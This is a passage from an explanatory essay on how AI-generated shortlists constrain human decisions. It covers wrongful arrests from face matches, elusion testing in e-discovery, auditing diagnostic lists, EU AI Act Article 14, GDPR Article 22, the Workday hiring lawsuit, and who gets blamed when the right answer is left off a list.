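It is unsettled whether an officer is personally liable for ignoring such a rule. In 2025, a federal judge called Woodruff's arrest troubling but dismissed her claim against the officer who prepared the warrant. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025), the judge found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked grounds for the arrest, and that the officer was not immediately aware of evidence that would have cleared Woodruff. An officer who has seen only one candidate and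 checked little else is less likely to know of such evidence.

In November 2026, another federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, let Osorio's suit against Kilmer proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports his view that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that Kilmer probably would not have gotten the warrant if he had fully explained how he reached his conclusion. Meredith refused, for now, to grant Kilmer the immunity that often protects officials from paying damages. The ruling came before trial, when a court takes the plaintiff's account as true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. A New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

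### Better examiners and better programs

In the passport experiment, even specialists picked a stranger on about a quarter of the lists without the applicant. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* summarises a 2018 study in which professionals made errors less than 10% of the time when they judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Combining one examiner's answers with those of the best program gave perfect accuracy on that test. But participants judged one pair at a time, so they never had to reject a whole list of look-alikes that a program had picked from a large database. The article also describes an examiner's mistake in a real case. Police arrested Steve Talley for bank robberies after his estranged ex-wife identified him in security footage, and an FBI facial examiner wrongly agreed with her.

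The programs have improved much more than the reviewers. In the 2014 NIST test that White and colleagues cite, leading programs put the right person in the top ten for 80% to 97% of searches of 1.6 million police photographs. By 2023, one program found the right match 99.88% of the time among 12 million faces, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Its maker, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), says it ranked first in every test on police photographs in the latest results and cut its errors on border-crossing images by more than 40% in a year. These gains may be smaller in police work, since NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warns that the low error rates come mostly from excellent photographs of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present.

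However, a lower miss rate does little when the suspect isn't in the database. Here too, coverage can't exceed the share of suspects who are in the database. If that share is 40%, the other 60% of searches return only innocent people, no matter how good the program is.

The relevant figure for those searches is the false positive rate, which a police department can lower by raising the threshold. Suppose it runs 1,000 searches, 400 of them for people in the database. With a threshold of zero, the other 600 searches all produce a list of innocent people. If the department raises the threshold until the false positive rate is 1%, only six of those 600 produce a list, and the other 594 come back empty. Detectives can learn from an empty result that they should look elsewhere, but not from a list of look-alikes. If the higher threshold also makes the program miss 5% of the people who are in the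 database, the department loses 20 of the 400 useful leads.

The loss would be larger with poor images. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the program often ranked the right person first but with a score too weak to distinguish the match from a false one. Newer programs have probably reduced that share for good photographs, but a detective would want the threshold lowered for pictures like blurred camera stills. A threshold also would not have protected Lipps if the photograph on the fake card really looked like her.

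Departments could at least find out how their own staff behave when the right person is missing. White and colleagues suggest slipping known matches into people's normal work to measure how many they overlook. A department could similarly slip in photographs of volunteers who are not in its database and count how often its reviewers name somebody.

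## Lawsuit documents that no lawyer reads

A fingerprint or face search leaves millions of records that nobody looks at. A search for documents in a lawsuit does too, but lawyers have a routine way of estimating what it missed. They read a random sample of the documents the software left out.

In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other in a stage called discovery. A company may hold millions of emails, too many for its lawyers to read. Grossman and Cormack describe the usual kind of technology-assisted review (TAR), in which a program learns from documents that people have labelled relevant or irrelevant, then ranks the remaining documents. The lawyers read from the top, hand over the relevant documents and leave the low-ranked ones unread. An American judge first approved the practice in 2012, and courts in Ireland, England and Australia had followed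 by the end of 2016.

Lawyers can pick as many documents from this shortlist as they like, because the documents aren't rival answers to one question. But the same objection applies. A lawyer who stops at the 50,000th document can't hand over the 60,000th, and may have no sign that it matters. The omission hurts the opposing side, which needed the document, and the company's own lawyers may be happier not looking. The judge in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* remarked that parties would sometimes rather not know what they had missed, because the answer can be bad.

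### Sampling the discarded pile

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 documents. The program selects 50,000. The lawyers read them and find 20,000 relevant ones. They then run an elusion test to find out what is in the other 950,000.

1. They draw 2,400 documents at random from the discarded pile and read them.
2. They find 12 relevant documents. The elusion rate, the share of the discarded pile that is relevant, is therefore about 12 ÷ 2,400 = 0.5%.
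3. They multiply that rate by the size of the pile, which gives 0.005 × 950,000 = 4,750 missed documents.
4. They calculate recall, the share of all the relevant documents that the review found. It is 20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 4,750), or about 81%.

Another random sample might have contained eight relevant documents or 17. The 95% confidence interval, the range of elusion rates reasonably compatible with 12 finds, runs from about 0.26% to 0.87%. That range corresponds to 2,500 to 8,300 missed documents and recall between 71% and 89%. If the two sides had agreed on 75% recall, this sample could not show whether the company had reached it.

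Lawyers therefore argue about sample sizes. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a 2024 dispute described by the law firm Sidley, the plaintiffs proposed 98% confidence with a margin of two percentage points, and OpenAI proposed 95% confidence with a margin of five. The usual formula gives a sample of about 3,400 documents for the plaintiffs' proposal and about 385 for OpenAI's. OpenAI's five-point margin is ten times the elusion rate in the example. A sample of 385 would contain about two relevant documents, and finding two would be consistent with any recall from 53% to 97%.

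A random sample with no relevant documents doesn't prove that the pile has none. If a share p of the pile is relevant, the chance that n random documents include no relevant one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If lawyers read 3,000 random documents and find no relevant ones, they can rule out an elusion rate above about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but a pile of 950,000 could still contain about 950 relevant documents.

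### A blind check of what people rejected

An elusion test covers only the documents the software discarded. Lawyers also misjudge documents they read, so *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of discovery specialists, warns that the test alone can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents that people have already labelled.

An order by the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018) sets out how to do this. It calls for a sample of 500 documents that lawyers marked relevant, 500 that they marked irrelevant and 2,000 that the software set aside. The table applies these sample sizes to the example, with invented results.

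| Pile | Size | Sample | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers marked relevant | 20,000 | 500 | 450 | 18,000 |
| Lawyers marked irrelevant | 30,000 | 500 | 25 | 1,500 |
| Software set aside | 950,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 4,750 |

Recall is now 18,000 ÷ 24,250, or about 74%, because the lawyers had wrongly marked some documents relevant and overlooked relevant ones that they read. The elusion rate is still 0.5%. The 1,500 overlooked documents are in-list errors, and the 4,750 that nobody read are out-of-list errors. The formula from the clinic gives the same recall: the software put about 80% of the relevant documents on the list and the lawyers recognised about 92% of those, and 0.80 × 0.92 is about 0.74.

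A lawyer who knows the case reads all 3,000 documents in one mixed batch, without learning which pile each came from or how anyone had labelled it. The FBI verifiers in the Mayfield case, by contrast, knew what their colleague had concluded. After the lawyer finishes, the opposing side receives the results and a copy of every relevant, non-privileged document that the review had missed. If the two sides disagree about whether the review is complete, a court-appointed expert called a special master decides, and either side can ask the judge to review that decision. The same check applies if lawyers read everything themselves, except that 2,500 documents come from those they rejected.

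Under the order, recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but does not prove one. Adequacy also depends on whether the missed documents are new and important or merely repeat what the other side already has. Documents often duplicate one another, so missing one email may do no harm. But a patient usually needs one particular diagnosis, so a hospital could not accept lists that left out the right one for a quarter of its patients.

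The order has been a model for later cases. In July 2026, the two sides in an antitrust case against Zelis and several health insurers filed a *Joint Progress Report* (2026) with an agreed protocol that uses the same three piles and requires at least 70% recall. Lawyers may not stop reading until no more than 10% to 15% of the last 1,000 or more documents they read are relevant. That rule alone would be weak evidence that few relevant documents remain, because the software chooses which documents they read next and may be ranking the remaining relevant ones too low. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) found that most stopping rules for this kind of review lack valid statistical guarantees, and they proposed rules based on random samples instead.

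None of these samples includes documents that a keyword search removed before the software started. The *Broiler Chicken* order assumes that the starting collection is adequate. If keywords catch 80% of the relevant documents and the later review finds 81% of those, overall recall is 65%. A&O Shearman's *AI In EDiscovery* (2026) points out an advantage of keywords. Anyone can see whether a document contains a word, so the opposing side can read the list and object to it.

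### The lawyer who signs

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(g) requires a lawyer to sign the discovery response. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, the signature certifies that a reasonable inquiry supports the response, and the rule has never required the lawyer to read every document. If software makes most of the decisions, the inquiry consists largely of the instructions the software received and the samples people checked. The lawyer answers for documents she never saw, but this arrangement is fairer than the doctor's because she can order a larger sample or continue the review before she signs.

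It is less settled whether the opposing side may see the results. In March 2025, the court in *Andersen v. Stability AI* noted that the defendants' proposed protocol did not mention validation, the testing of a review for what it missed. EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific* (2025) quotes the court's view that a protocol should address validation meaningfully. In July 2026, defendants in a case about class action settlements argued that Rule 26(g) requires no particular form of validation. eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs on Most Disputed Items* (2026) reports that Judge John Bates sided with the plaintiffs, writing that without some validation "discovery would be a black box". He also allowed technology-assisted review (TAR) only if the sides agreed on a protocol first.

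Language models have made the question more pressing. Traditional TAR learns from documents that lawyers have labelled, but a language model can follow written instructions without them. TransPerfect Legal's *EEOC v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) reports that the two sides in that case proposed a protocol naming generative AI as an agreed way to decide relevance.

*Schulte v. LinkedIn* went further. LinkedIn ran 25 keyword searches and gave the resulting 204,444 documents to Relativity aiR, a language-model tool that would make the final decision on each one's relevance. People would check those decisions only by reading samples from each category the tool produced. Andrew Peck, the retired judge who had approved TAR in 2012, and a colleague at the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the ruling as the first in which a federal court accepted generative AI in this role, although the plaintiffs never challenged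 its use.

The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of human reviewers, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) explains that the existing protocol required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using technology-assisted review, and that courts discourage inquiries into how an opponent searched unless there is a specific sign that the search failed. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents as such a sign.

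This rule makes sense because lawsuits would take even longer if each side could investigate every search by the other. But only LinkedIn held the data needed to measure elusion, so the plaintiffs had to show a gap without the figure most likely to reveal one. They could still look for missing email threads or compare what they received with documents from elsewhere, but these checks would miss any omission that left no such trace.

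A week later, a court in the same federal district issued an order in *James v. Cerebras* that gave the requesting side nearly everything the LinkedIn plaintiffs had wanted, because the parties had agreed to it. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) concludes that lawyers should bargain for such figures at the start of a case. Someone whose diagnosis depends on a shortlist has no similar chance to bargain. In England, the Competition Appeal Tribunal declined in December 2025 to require or forbid AI-assisted review, and said it was acceptable when it assists human reviewers under rigorous checks.

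### What a low elusion rate can hide

The *Cerebras* agreement also sets a test that can mislead. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), people must check a sample of the documents that the AI excludes, with 95% confidence and a margin of two points, and the elusion rate should not exceed 3%. That margin requires a sample of about 2,400 documents, the number in the example. But 3% of the 950,000 excluded documents is 28,500 missed documents, so a review that found 20,000 could pass with recall as low as 41%.

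The problem is worst when relevant documents are rare. If the lawyers in the example had found only 1,000 relevant documents instead of 20,000, with the same elusion rate of 0.5%, they would have missed 4,750, and recall would be 17%. Yet rarity is a common reason for choosing elusion testing. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* explains that when few documents are relevant, measuring recall directly becomes burdensome, and elusion testing is easier. According to e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012), measuring recall to within five points takes about 400 relevant documents. If 1% of a collection is relevant, lawyers would have to read about 40,000 random documents to find them. A remedy that requires less reading is to convert every elusion rate into an estimate of recall, with its interval, before anyone decides whether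 the rate is low enough.

Mistakes by the people reading the sample also matter more when relevant documents are rare. If they wrongly mark one irrelevant document in 200 as relevant, a sample of 2,400 from the discarded pile will produce about 12 false finds even if the pile contains nothing relevant. If they interpret relevance too narrowly, they will miss the same documents in the sample that they missed in the review, and the estimate will be too favorable.

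In the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) case against Uber, Uber's reviewers had marked only about 10% of documents as relevant. Uber said its search terms were broad, while the FTC suspected that the reviewers were interpreting relevance too narrowly. In July 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson saw no way to settle this without data and ordered Uber to hand over 300 random documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant while training the software. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) adds that he refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85% because the deadline was 11 days away. The sample helps because someone with the opposite interest reads it. A year earlier, in litigation over sexual assaults on passengers, a court let Uber review samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity and dispute their lawyers' decisions, according to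 JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*.

If one memo among the 950,000 would decide the case, a random sample of 2,400 also has only about a 0.25% chance of including it. Searching for the memo directly, for instance by reading the messages between two executives in the week of a key meeting, works better, but only if the lawyers know enough to suspect that it exists. Recall and precision (the share of selected documents that are relevant) give a decisive memo the same weight as a routine one. Cameron (2026), in *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, objected when the judge in a mock hearing accepted a language model's review based on those two figures.

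### Auditing a shortlist of answers

A hospital that makes doctors choose from a list can adapt the method but not copy it exactly. A lawyer can read a discarded document and judge whether it is relevant, but a disease picked at random from the thousands left off a patient's list would almost always be the wrong diagnosis, whether or not the list was good. The hospital has to sample cases instead. For a random share of patients, the doctor sees no list and may record any diagnosis. The program still makes and stores a list, so the hospital can compare it with her diagnosis afterwards.

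Suppose the hospital sees 20,000 patients a year and audits 5% of them, or 1,000. As in the earlier clinic example, the doctors correctly diagnose about 80% of patients on their own, and the hidden lists omit the right diagnosis for 50 of the 1,000. The doctors get 20 of those 50 right. Because they also make mistakes, their answers are off the list for perhaps 120 patients in total, so an off-list answer doesn't prove that the list was wrong. The hospital has to check those 120 against later tests or a specialist's opinion.

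That limited check finds the 20 patients whom a doctor diagnosed correctly but whose diagnosis the list omitted. The designers assume that a list can harm a patient only by omitting the right answer. If so, these 20 are the cases of counterfactual harm, or 2% of the sample (95% confidence interval about 1.2% to 3.1%). To estimate coverage, the hospital would need a confirmed diagnosis for all 1,000 patients, since doctors and lists sometimes miss the same disease. Those confirmed cases could also serve as new calibration data, which an enforced list can't supply because using it doesn't reveal which correct diagnoses it omitted.

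If doctors are right 85.5% of the time with the list and 80% without it, auditing 1,000 patients leads to about 55 more wrong diagnoses. Auditing only 200 patients would reduce that to 11, but the hospital would expect to find just four harmful omissions, and the interval for their rate would run from about 0.5% to 5%. These figures assume that the list helps, which a hospital doesn't know if it has never tested the list on its own patients. If the list does more harm than good, the audited patients are better off without it.

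The doctor could instead write down her own diagnosis before seeing the list. Patients still benefit from the program, and the hospital learns what she would have diagnosed without it. But this takes longer, and committing to a diagnosis first may change how she uses the list, so the hospital can't use these cases to measure how accurate her ordinary work is. Alternatively, a second doctor could diagnose a random set of past patients from their files, without the list. This doesn't affect any patient's care, but the second doctor can't examine the patients or ask about anything missing from their files.

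Either way, the hospital pays for skilled people to do work the program was meant to save. Lawyers face the same pressure. In the *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026), 23 respondents priced both review by generative AI and review by a lawyer on site, and 18 of them put the AI in a lower price band per document. As the software gets cheaper, the sample that people read makes up more of the bill and becomes tempting to cut.

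The hospital can audit more often where it most expects omissions. In its example, the *Broiler Chicken* order samples one in 40 of the documents marked relevant and one in 475 of those set aside, then scales up each result separately. Similarly, the hospital could audit 20% of patients in a group that its calibration data barely cover and 2% of everyone else. It would learn more about the group most at risk, but patients in that group would lose the program's help ten times as often.

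Lawyers and the hospital also have different options after a bad result. Lawyers who find too many relevant documents in their sample can go back to the pile and read further down the ranking. The hospital can lengthen its future lists, but if the 2% harm rate holds for the 19,000 patients it did not audit, about 380 of them have already received a wrong diagnosis that their doctor would have avoided alone. The audit doesn't identify these patients, so the hospital would have to review the unaudited cases to find them.

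## The right to override in European law, and who is blamed

The hospital in that example could decide whether doctors had to choose from the list. In the European Union, the AI Act will soon limit that freedom. Its strictest design requirements apply to systems classed as high-risk, including many used in hiring, policing and medicine, and Article 14 covers how people oversee them.

### What Article 14 requires

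Article 14 is mainly about what providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, must make possible. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the wording as amended in July 2026. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. "As appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to:

- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
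- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, especially when it offers information or recommendations for a person's decision;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or else "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

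The provider can build the means into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both.

Point (b) is meant to keep people aware of the risk of over-reliance, but that awareness does little to help them notice when the right answer is missing from the shortlist. Article 14 also doesn't mention the opposite mistake, abandoning a good shortlist, which designers lock the list to prevent.

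A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising people from street cameras. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law may waive this for police and border work. Two people are more likely than one to reject a look-alike, but neither can add the right person to the system's shortlist.

### When the duties apply

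The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment and law enforcement. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

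Late technical standards helped cause the delay, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that these dates are fixed even if the standards are still missing. Systems already on the market when the duties start are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A private clinic that bought a diagnostic program in 2027 might therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying.

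The newest official guidance, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), covers which systems are high-risk but not what Article 14 requires of them. It appeared in May and was still a draft in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has promised separate guidance on the requirements for high-risk systems.

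The draft still matters for shortlists. A provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class simply by adding a human to the process. It can claim an exemption for a narrow procedural task. Under the draft, software that sorts a visa applicant's documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates may qualify, but not if it filters out or hides documents or labels them "less useful".

The European Commission's *Employment* applies similar reasoning to hiring. It classes a tool that gives recruiters the "top 5 candidates" as high-risk, even if they may override the list or add to it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decision. Software that only organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search may be exempt. So the Commission treats filtering out people or documents as more than clerical work.

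### Does an enforced shortlist comply?

No court has had to decide whether an enforced shortlist satisfies Article 14, since the duties don't apply yet. What follows is interpretation.

Read strictly, the Act requires that an override be possible in each case, and the phrase "in any particular situation" supports this reading. A doctor who must choose from the program's list can override its ranking but not its selection. The Act's definition of an AI system counts both recommendations and decisions as outputs. The list is a recommendation for the diagnoses it includes, but it works as a decision to exclude every other disease, and the doctor can't reverse that decision.

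The article's structure supports the same reading. Point (e) already provides for stopping the system, so point (d) would add almost nothing if a stop button were enough. The stated aim of oversight is also to reduce risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as the risk from a list known to omit the right diagnosis for 5% of patients.

Under a looser reading, the power to stop using the system would be enough. This reading could be defended by pointing to the words "as appropriate and proportionate" and to the rule that oversight must suit the risks and the context. If doctors made fewer mistakes with a locked list than with an open one, locking it would reduce risks to health. But the evidence so far comes from online workers labelling blurred photographs, so a provider would need similar results from doctors to argue this.

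The word "or" in point (d) may also support the looser reading. The overseer must be able to decide not to use the system or to override it in some other way. A doctor who may close the program and diagnose the patient herself has the first of these powers.

This argument helps less than it seems to, because point (d) concerns a particular situation. The doctor must be able to close the program for this patient, so a switch that lets the head of the department turn it off for everyone would not be enough. If any doctor may close the program for any patient and record her own diagnosis, the list is close to an open one.

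The strict reading fits the words better. "Proportionate" leaves a court some room to accept a locked list where omissions do little harm and the evidence for locking is strong, but a locked list would be hard to justify where a missed diagnosis can kill.

Neither reading helps a doctor who doesn't suspect that the clot is missing, because she won't override the list or stop the program. Point (a) may help her more, because the limitations she must be able to understand arguably include how often the lists omit the right answer, and for which patients. On that view, a provider that knows its lists usually miss certain rare diseases would have to say so.

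### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law is concerned with whether a person made the decision at all, rather than with what powers the overseer has.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions about people. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), it applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree. Such a decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. According to TLT, a law firm, the exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with explicit consent, or permitted by EU or national law.

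The leading case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, who had a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed, holding in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding behind this, that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, concludes that the credit agency, and not just the lender, must therefore comply with Article 22.

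The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If the bank alone counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The same reasoning could apply to a step that removes options. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, the software lists ten of them, and a recruiter reads those ten applications and hires one person. The recruiter has rejected nine applicants, and the software has rejected 390. SCHUFA's client could lend to somebody with a low score, and presumably sometimes did. A recruiter who can't see the other 390 applications can never choose one of them, so leaving those applicants off the list looks even more like a decision than SCHUFA's score did. This too is interpretation, because the judgment concerned a score and not a shortlist.

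Letting recruiters look beyond the shortlist wouldn't necessarily change the answer, because the test depends on what they do with the software's output. If they may look at the other 390 applications but hire from them once in 300 jobs, they are probably drawing strongly on the software. An employer who wanted to argue otherwise would need records of how often its recruiters looked further and what they did next.

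The clinic's case is less clear. A wrong diagnosis can affect a patient as seriously as a refused loan, but the doctor makes a real choice between the listed diseases, and a court might see the list as only information for her. Or it might find that the program itself had decided that nobody in the clinic would treat the patient for a clot. Police searches raise separate questions, because a different EU directive governs police use of personal data.

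If Article 22 applies and the decision is permitted because of a contract or the person's consent, that person has a right to human intervention and may contest the decision. To help an applicant the software had left out, the reviewer would need the power to put the applicant back on the list, not just choose from it.

### Applicants no person saw

An American lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, is testing whether the maker of screening software is legally responsible for the applicants its software rejects. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), he was rejected for all of them, often within minutes and frequently before anyone at the employer had opened his file.

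Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 instead of the employers. He argues that Workday acted as their agent and is therefore liable under federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let that argument go forward. According to the law firm Akin, she found it plausible that employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those alleging disparate impact, meaning that the software disadvantaged some groups whether or not anyone intended it.

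Workday gives much the same answer as SCHUFA. In a statement in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, it denies that its tools make hiring decisions and says customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". But an employer can control its settings without controlling the decision on each applicant. If it decides to read only the highest-ranked applications, nobody there considers the people further down.

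Mobley had an unusual clue that nobody had read his applications, because he received so many rejections so quickly. Most applicants send fewer applications and receive only a polite refusal. Even an instant rejection doesn't prove that an AI was involved, because an employer can automatically apply a rule of its own, such as a required licence, without any AI.

Disparate impact claims suit this kind of omission because they don't require knowing who should have been hired. Suppose the software lists 100 of 1,000 men and 50 of 1,000 equally qualified women. Women are then half as likely as men to reach a recruiter, and a plaintiff can show this from the numbers of applicants and listed candidates alone. Measuring coverage requires knowing the right answer in every case. But the plaintiffs must get the data from Workday and its customers, and the defence can reply that the criteria were related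 to the job.

In May 2025, Judge Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join the age claim. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. She answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice" (quoted in People of Color in Tech, 2026).

The law behind these claims is contested as well. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using the disparate impact theory, though private plaintiffs can still rely on it. HR Dive reports that Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, as two federal appeals courts have held.

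In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked for class status for their race, sex, age and disability claims, which would let a few people sue on behalf of everybody affected. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* describes the proposed class as applicants whom Workday's tools screened, ranked, scored, shortlisted or rejected. The plaintiffs argue that the tools apply the same screening logic for every employer, so one trial could decide whether that logic discriminates.

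Workday opposed the request on 10 November. According to Boursorama's French-language report *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, the company argues that the plaintiffs have not shown that it made hiring decisions for its customers. It says most of those customers have never used one of the three disputed features, which compares an applicant's skills with those in the job advertisement. Workday also asked the judge to undo the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. She is due to hear arguments on class status in March 2027.

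Judge Lin has therefore accepted only that the software's maker could be liable. To win, the plaintiffs will have to show what the tools did at particular employers, which is harder to do in a single case if recruiters used the tools differently. An enforced shortlist would make this easier, because no recruiter could have reached the applicants left off it.

### Blame for the nearest person

These laws can place some responsibility on the maker of a list, but juries and the public may still blame the person who used it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system can similarly take the blame, even if she had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the organisation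 behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, and the operators acted on that signal. Early accounts blamed much of the accident on operator error. Like the doctor with three plausible diagnoses, the operators had no clear sign that their information was incomplete.

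In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults, acting as mock jurors, to judge a doctor who had received advice from an AI. Each participant read one of four stories, in which the AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged doctors less harshly for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care offered no similar protection.

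Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarise the American evidence as showing that jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI recommendations. They ran a randomized trial to test whether this also holds in countries where court-appointed experts, not lay jurors, assess the doctor's conduct.

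If jurors do think this way, doctors have a reason to choose from an AI's list even when they are free to go outside it. A doctor who picks a listed diagnosis and is wrong can say that she followed the AI's advice, whereas if she adds her own and is wrong, she has rejected that advice. An open list could therefore limit doctors' choices much as an enforced one does.

A mock-juror study by Bernstein and co-authors (2025) comes closer to the problem of omissions. More than a thousand participants read about a radiologist on trial for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions no AI was involved, and in others an AI had either flagged the abnormality or missed it too. In the brain bleed case, nearly three-quarters of jurors sided against the radiologist when the AI had found the bleed, compared with about half when the AI had missed it. The gap was smaller in the cancer case.

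In the case most relevant to shortlists, where the AI missed the abnormality, jurors blamed the radiologist about as often as when she used no AI. That was defensible, since she could see the scan herself and was free to report a bleed the AI had missed. Jurors might be more lenient if they were told that a doctor was not allowed to enter the right diagnosis, but the study didn't test a shortlist that doctors had to choose from.

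Other work on blame leaves the same question open. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, participants judged a fictional legal decision that had given too little weight to mitigating information. The scenarios changed the AI's role, the person's authority and her chances to intervene all at once, so the researchers can't tell which of these affected the blame. They suggest testing explicit disclosure that the AI lacked crucial information in a later experiment. An experiment on shortlists would need to vary whether the right answer was listed, whether the person could choose an answer outside the list, and whether jurors knew both facts.

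Professionals disagree about who should be legally responsible for an AI system's bad outcome. In a European Society of Radiology survey, cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear this responsibility, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### What a stated miss rate does for responsibility

Defenders of enforced lists can argue that they make responsibility clearer, because the designer has accepted a known rate of omissions in advance. If the program stores its lists and the correct diagnoses later become known, anyone can tell which errors the doctor made when the correct diagnosis was on the list (9.5 per 100 patients in the clinic example) and which occurred when the list omitted it (five per 100).

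An open list blurs that division. When the list omits the clot and the doctor chooses pneumonia, the designer can say she was free to add the clot, and she can reply that the program led her away from it. Neither claim is easy to check. On this argument, the freedom to leave the list turns the doctor into a crumple zone, because it makes every omission partly her fault.

The argument is sound, but it relies on people finding out the right answers, and it shows who caused an omission without showing that anyone is liable for it. A designer who promised 95% coverage and delivered it has kept the promise, even though the list omitted the right diagnosis for 5% of patients. A court could find that this rate was reasonable and that nobody was at fault, which would leave those patients with no one to claim against even if they knew exactly where the error came from.

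Proving harm is also difficult. In the clinic example, the doctor would have diagnosed two of the five patients correctly on her own. A patient who sues for negligence must usually show that the mistake more likely than not caused the injury. If nothing distinguishes the five, each has only a 40% chance of being one of the two, so all five could lose although the list harmed two of them. Some American states allow compensation for a lost chance of a better outcome, which would help these patients. A record of what the doctor thought before she saw the list would also help, by identifying the two.

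The stated miss rate is an average, so a designer who wanted to take responsibility in any useful sense would also have to state the rate for the groups she could have measured, such as patients with particular rare diseases.

Bernstein and co-authors told some jurors how often the AI was wrong, and those jurors tended to be more lenient towards the radiologist. This is some evidence that publishing a miss rate could protect overseers, but it doesn't show that jurors would blame the designer instead.

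The organisation that locks the list also bears some of the blame, since a designer may sell the same program with or without the lock. A lawyer who signs for a document search can order a larger sample first, but a doctor can't change the hospital's settings before she records a diagnosis. A patient's file could make up for some of this if it recorded the list the doctor saw, the list's stated miss rate and who decided that she could not go outside it.

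## A wildfire game in which the AI decides which moves are allowed

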